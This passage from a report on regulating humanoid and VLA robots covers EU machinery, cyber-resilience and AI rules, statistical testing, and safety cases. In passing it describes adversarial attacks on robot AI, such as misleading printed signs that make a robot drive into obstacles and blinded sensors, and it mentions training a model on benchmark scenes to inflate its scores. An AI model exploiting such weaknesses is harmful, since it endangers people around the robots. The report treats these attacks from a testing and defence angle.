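The regulation fits a robot arm better than a humanoid. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over and to cut the energy to their motors once they have stopped. A humanoid can't meet both requirements while standing, because it would fall over without power to its motors.

The rules leave manufacturers some discretion. A machine may keep its motors powered during an operational stop if it monitors that it stays still. An emergency stop may trigger protective movements, such as crouching before the power goes off. Where current technology can't fully achieve an objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. Manufacturers therefore have to justify their solutions in a risk assessment, and two of them could reach different conclusions about the same fall.

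Technical standards usually settle such questions. They are voluntary, but the authorities presume that a product meets the matching legal requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has officially recognised for that purpose. ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. The 2025 edition incorporated the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 and added cybersecurity requirements. The standard is written for an arm fixed to the floor or to a mobile platform, so it doesn't help much with a machine that has to keep its balance. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively. Until it is ready, a buyer should ask for the manufacturer's own evidence about falls.

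### When a neural network does the protecting

Under the Machinery Regulation, most manufacturers may assess their own machines. But an independent body must always assess "self-evolving" systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). A safety function is one whose failure could increase the risk to people.

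A VLA that chooses how to pick up a box doesn't perform a safety function if a conventional monitor stops the arm near people, but the neural networks that determine whether a humanoid can stop or must fall probably do perform one. Keeping learned software out of the parts that protect people is good engineering, and this distinction gives manufacturers another reason to do it.

The scope of "self-evolving" is less clear. A network that stopped learning before it left the factory does not evolve in any ordinary sense. Gowling WLG reads the rule as covering any machine learning used for safety, but IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations considered the meaning unsettled.

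The AI Act was going to add its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, changed that. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. They cover matters such as human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. In principle, manufacturers will no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

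Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers in a two-year limbo. Its example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a colleague, with no record that would show why. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for other regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery would probably have had to wait anyway. The commentary also goes too far in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since the regulation requires limits and records for learning systems. Its better point is that nobody has to follow requirements the Commission has yet to write, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can still block them.

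### Reporting flaws and fixing them

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers both humanoids and phones because it applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under the first two requirements in its list, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025), manufacturers must not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and its default settings must be secure unless a business customer agrees otherwise.

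These duties apply from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers have had to report serious problems since September 11, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines:

1. Within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw, or of a severe security incident, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
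2. Within 72 hours, it sends a full notification.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, flaws that researchers find in good faith don't require a report unless somebody exploits them. The flaws Laflamme found in the G1 would therefore not have triggered the reporting duty by themselves. The 2024 incidents in which strangers shouted through robot vacuum cleaners would probably have triggered it if they had happened in Europe after the rule took effect.

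The reporting duty also covers older products, and it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting them. The main duties do not apply to a robot that reaches the market before December 11, 2027, unless somebody substantially modifies it later. The manufacturer of such a robot may therefore have to report that criminals are exploiting a flaw but have no duty under this law to fix it.

Manufacturers of newer products must handle vulnerabilities for a support period. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the minimum as five years, but adds that this won't suit every product. A factory that plans to run a robot arm for 15 years should check the support period before buying.

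According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law treats a cloud service as part of the product if it processes data remotely, the manufacturer is responsible for its design, and the product would lose a function without it. Unitree's cloud service for Bluetooth keys could well qualify. But the support duty concerns vulnerabilities, so that duty alone would not have required Humane to keep its servers running for pin owners.

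Most manufacturers will assess their own compliance. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* explains that only "important" and "critical" products face stricter procedures, and that the harmonised standards manufacturers need for self-assessment were not yet available in September 2026.

### The rules for a phone

The EU's radio-equipment rules already apply to phones, and they also apply to humanoids with Wi-Fi. Since August 1, 2025, radio devices that connect to the internet must avoid harming networks and protect personal data, and those that handle money must also guard against fraud. The EU has recognised a standard for these rules, but following it brings no presumption of compliance if the owner can choose not to set a password. That restriction matters because of default passwords like the one on Unitree's Go1.

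The table compares a warehouse humanoid with a phone.

| Rules | Humanoid | Phone | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | No | From January 20, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Yes | Yes | Since September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties | Yes | Yes | From December 11, 2027 |
| Radio-equipment security | Yes, if it goes online by radio | Yes | Since August 1, 2025 |
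| AI Act | High-risk requirements, through the Machinery Regulation | Mostly a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | By August 2, 2028 for machinery; since August 2, 2026 for the duty to tell people |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Useful for the arms, less so for balance | No | Voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Intended for industrial robots that balance | No | In preparation |

Many rules therefore cover data and security on phones, but few cover what a phone's assistant does with its owner's authority. An assistant that sends an embarrassing message to the wrong person may still comply with every requirement in the table.

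### American limits on foreign drones

The United States has relied more on a device's country of origin. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. New models on the list can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the country, though people may keep using models the commission approved earlier. In January 2026, it exempted some drones until the end of the year, including those vetted by the Pentagon and those with enough American content. Exemptions can change quickly, so importers should check the current list. The December listing covers aircraft, so it doesn't apply to Chinese humanoids or robot dogs.

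The argument for restricting products by country of origin is that no test of a finished product can reveal what its supplier will put in a later update. An origin rule reduces that risk but doesn't address careless design, so it can exclude a well-protected foreign drone and admit an American one with a default password.

### What a run without failures shows

Whoever assesses a robot, whether the manufacturer or an independent body, needs evidence that it seldom fails. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

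(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one minute per trial, this takes 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous testing. If the robot fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 47,000 trials in total.

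Small experiments therefore prove little about rare failures. Even if Agarwal's physical arm had never touched the hazard in its 16 filtered runs, the upper bound on its contact rate would have been 17%.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs in one building are not. Suppose testers run a robot 300 times in each of 100 warehouses. If the robot's failures depend on the lighting, it will fail either often or hardly ever in any given warehouse. The testers have 30,000 runs but only 100 independent samples of lighting, so if the robot never fails, they can conclude only that the problem affects fewer than about 3% of warehouses.

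Trials alone are an impractical way to verify the most demanding safety functions. Feng and colleagues trace the traditional approach to IEC 61508, a standard that assigns safety functions to integrity levels. For functions in constant use, the third of its four levels permits less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Showing this by trial would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine. Engineers instead combine known failure rates for the parts with an analysis of how those parts can fail together. This works for relays and brakes, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the weights of a VLA.

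### When an outsider chooses the trial

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, but an outsider looks for conditions in which it fails. Suppose a certain printed sign always makes a robot drive into an obstacle, and the robot would meet that sign by chance once in a billion runs. The sign has a 0.003% chance of appearing in 30,000 ordinary trials, so the robot would almost certainly pass, even though it would fail every time somebody held up the sign.

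Testers therefore have to search for failures, as an attacker would. In a penetration test, skilled people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A failed attempt can't be turned into a probability, because the result depends on how much time, skill and access the testers had. Laflamme needed about three months to find his flaws in the G1, so a one-week test might have missed them. Similarly, a manufacturer that tested only plain misleading signs would not find out how much better optimised ones work.

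A report on a penetration test should state how long the testers worked, what they could access and whether they had the source code. IEC 62443, a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems, has four security levels, as FIPS 140-3 does. It similarly defines each level by the threat it protects against, from casual or accidental misuse to attackers with specialist skills, high motivation and large resources. A buyer can then specify which threats a machine must withstand instead of asking only for a "secure" machine.

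### Deliberate faults and simulated kitchens

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause failures that a device should survive. They might freeze a camera image, cut the radio link or flip bits in a processor, as Wan and colleagues did. When a test simulates an attack, the timing matters as much as the fault. A test of the hospital drone should cut its link when it is far from home and would face a headwind on the way back, because an attacker would choose that moment to jam it.

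Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often a robot's fallback works after an injected fault, how long it takes, and how quickly hardware safety switches respond. These measurements are more useful to an operator than a general safety score. The Machinery Regulation gives owners some help with testing by requiring manufacturers, where applicable, to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, and to supply any special equipment this needs.

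Feng and colleagues also call for closed-loop benchmarks, in which each movement changes what the robot observes next. Testing a model on a set of photographs measures how often it makes wrong decisions, but not whether the robot would recover from them. The main tests from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections each cover part of the problem.

| Test | What the researchers varied | What they counted | What it misses |
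|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera, lighting, wording, layout | Finished tasks | Collisions on the way, deliberate attacks |
| LIBERO-RIG | Wear, calibration, timing | Finished tasks | Deliberate attacks |
| SafeLIBERO | Obstacles near the arm | Collisions and finished tasks | Tampering, harms other than collisions |
| CHAI | Misleading signs | Wrong decisions, and landings in a simulator | Injuries and damage, other kinds of attack |
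| PROTEA | Harmful steps in household plans | Plans that a judge flagged | The robot's actual movements |

None of these tests measures how a whole robot responds to an attacker who combines methods, for instance by blinding a distance sensor and then holding up a sign. Li and colleagues, who reviewed more than 500 papers, list the fragility of systems that combine several senses as an overlooked problem. The first three benchmarks also run in simulation, mostly with a robot arm at a table, so they can't show whether a humanoid would break somebody's foot.

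Another weakness of public benchmarks as legal tests is that a manufacturer can train its model on the published scenes until it scores well. Fei and colleagues, for example, raised one model's result by training it on altered scenes. Such training may improve a robot, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the robot will perform in unfamiliar rooms, so an assessor needs some scenes that the manufacturer has never seen.

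### Field records and safety cases

Field records avoid artificial scenes, but rare harms take a long time to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The figure follows from the rule of three, applied to a human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

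Waymo's 7,000 crossings of dark traffic signals in one day are useful evidence of how its cars handle dark signals. But they all happened during one power cut in one city, and the software has changed since. A field record without incidents is also weak evidence about attacks if no capable attacker has yet taken an interest.

A safety case is a structured argument, using different kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is based on safety cases. It sets no required number of test miles, but the developer must justify each claim, including claims about what happens after the vehicle goes into service.

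For the delivery robot in the earlier examples, the main claim might be that it won't hit a pedestrian on a hospital's dry floors. That rests on smaller claims:

- The distance sensor detects a person at least 2 metres ahead. Trials with people of different heights and clothing support this.
- The monitor reacts within 0.25 seconds, even when the main processor is hot. Timing tests in a heated chamber support this.
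- The brakes slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared. Brake tests at full load support this.
- An outsider can't change the speed limit. Signature checks and a penetration test support this.

If the hospital starts washing its floors during the day, readers of the argument can find the claim that no longer holds, which they couldn't do with an average benchmark score.

People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Reviewers should therefore be independent, and someone should be assigned to try to prove the safety case wrong.

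### Certifying a version that has to change

Safety assessors want to examine a fixed version of the software, since any change could invalidate their tests, but security engineers want to change it as soon as they learn of a flaw. If a manufacturer needs three weeks to repeat 30,000 trials on one robot, its customers remain exposed to the flaw in the meantime. Splitting the trials among ten robots cuts this to about two days, but the manufacturer may also have to wait for an outside assessor.

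The regulators' answer depends on whether an update is a "substantial modification", which legally makes the result a new product. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, a security update usually doesn't count, but it may if it changes the product's purpose or creates risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for example by adding a connection that outsiders can reach. A manufacturer can't avoid the question by hiding a new feature in a security update, according to a passage of the law reproduced by Springlex. When a change is substantial, the manufacturer can reuse earlier tests for the parts that stayed the same, according to Linklaters' account of the draft guidance.

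The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, counts only changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that create or increase a danger, and that require new protective measures. This lets manufacturers plan for updates from the start, but it may also tempt careless ones to describe almost any update as planned.

Manufacturers complain mainly about having to comply with two overlapping laws on different dates. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool makers' association CECIMO and its partners, asks the EU to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements until those of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, almost 11 months later. It argues that the necessary standards will arrive only in late 2026. IBF Solutions reports that the industry groups estimate the cost at more than 1 million euros for each basic machine design, and up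 to 5 million extra for some manufacturers.

ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay, arguing that manufacturers have known about the dangers of remote access for years and that those who haven't prepared by now wouldn't do so with more time. The July 2026 amendment changed three articles of the Machinery Regulation but not its starting date. The complaint about late standards is fair, especially for small companies, but the published attacks on robots exploited missing logins and shared keys, which manufacturers can fix without a new standard.

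Security researchers give more weight to releasing patches quickly. The longer a patch waits for certification, the more time attackers have to exploit published flaws, which AI can do cheaply, according to research cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Researchers also need manufacturers to say which version contains the fix, which Unitree failed to do for the G1. But a rushed patch can stop a whole fleet or change how a robot brakes, and a security researcher testing a single robot may not notice.

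The amount of retesting should depend on what the patch can affect. A fix that adds a login to the Bluetooth set-up can go out within days if separate hardware prevents that program from reaching the motors. A new set of VLA weights can change every movement the robot makes, even if the manufacturer trained it only to ignore misleading signs, so it needs the long test again. In the meantime, the operator can switch off the vulnerable connection or lower the robot's speed. The manufacturer can prepare by having the assessor certify the speed limits and the monitor separately from the model, and by agreeing which tests each kind of update requires.
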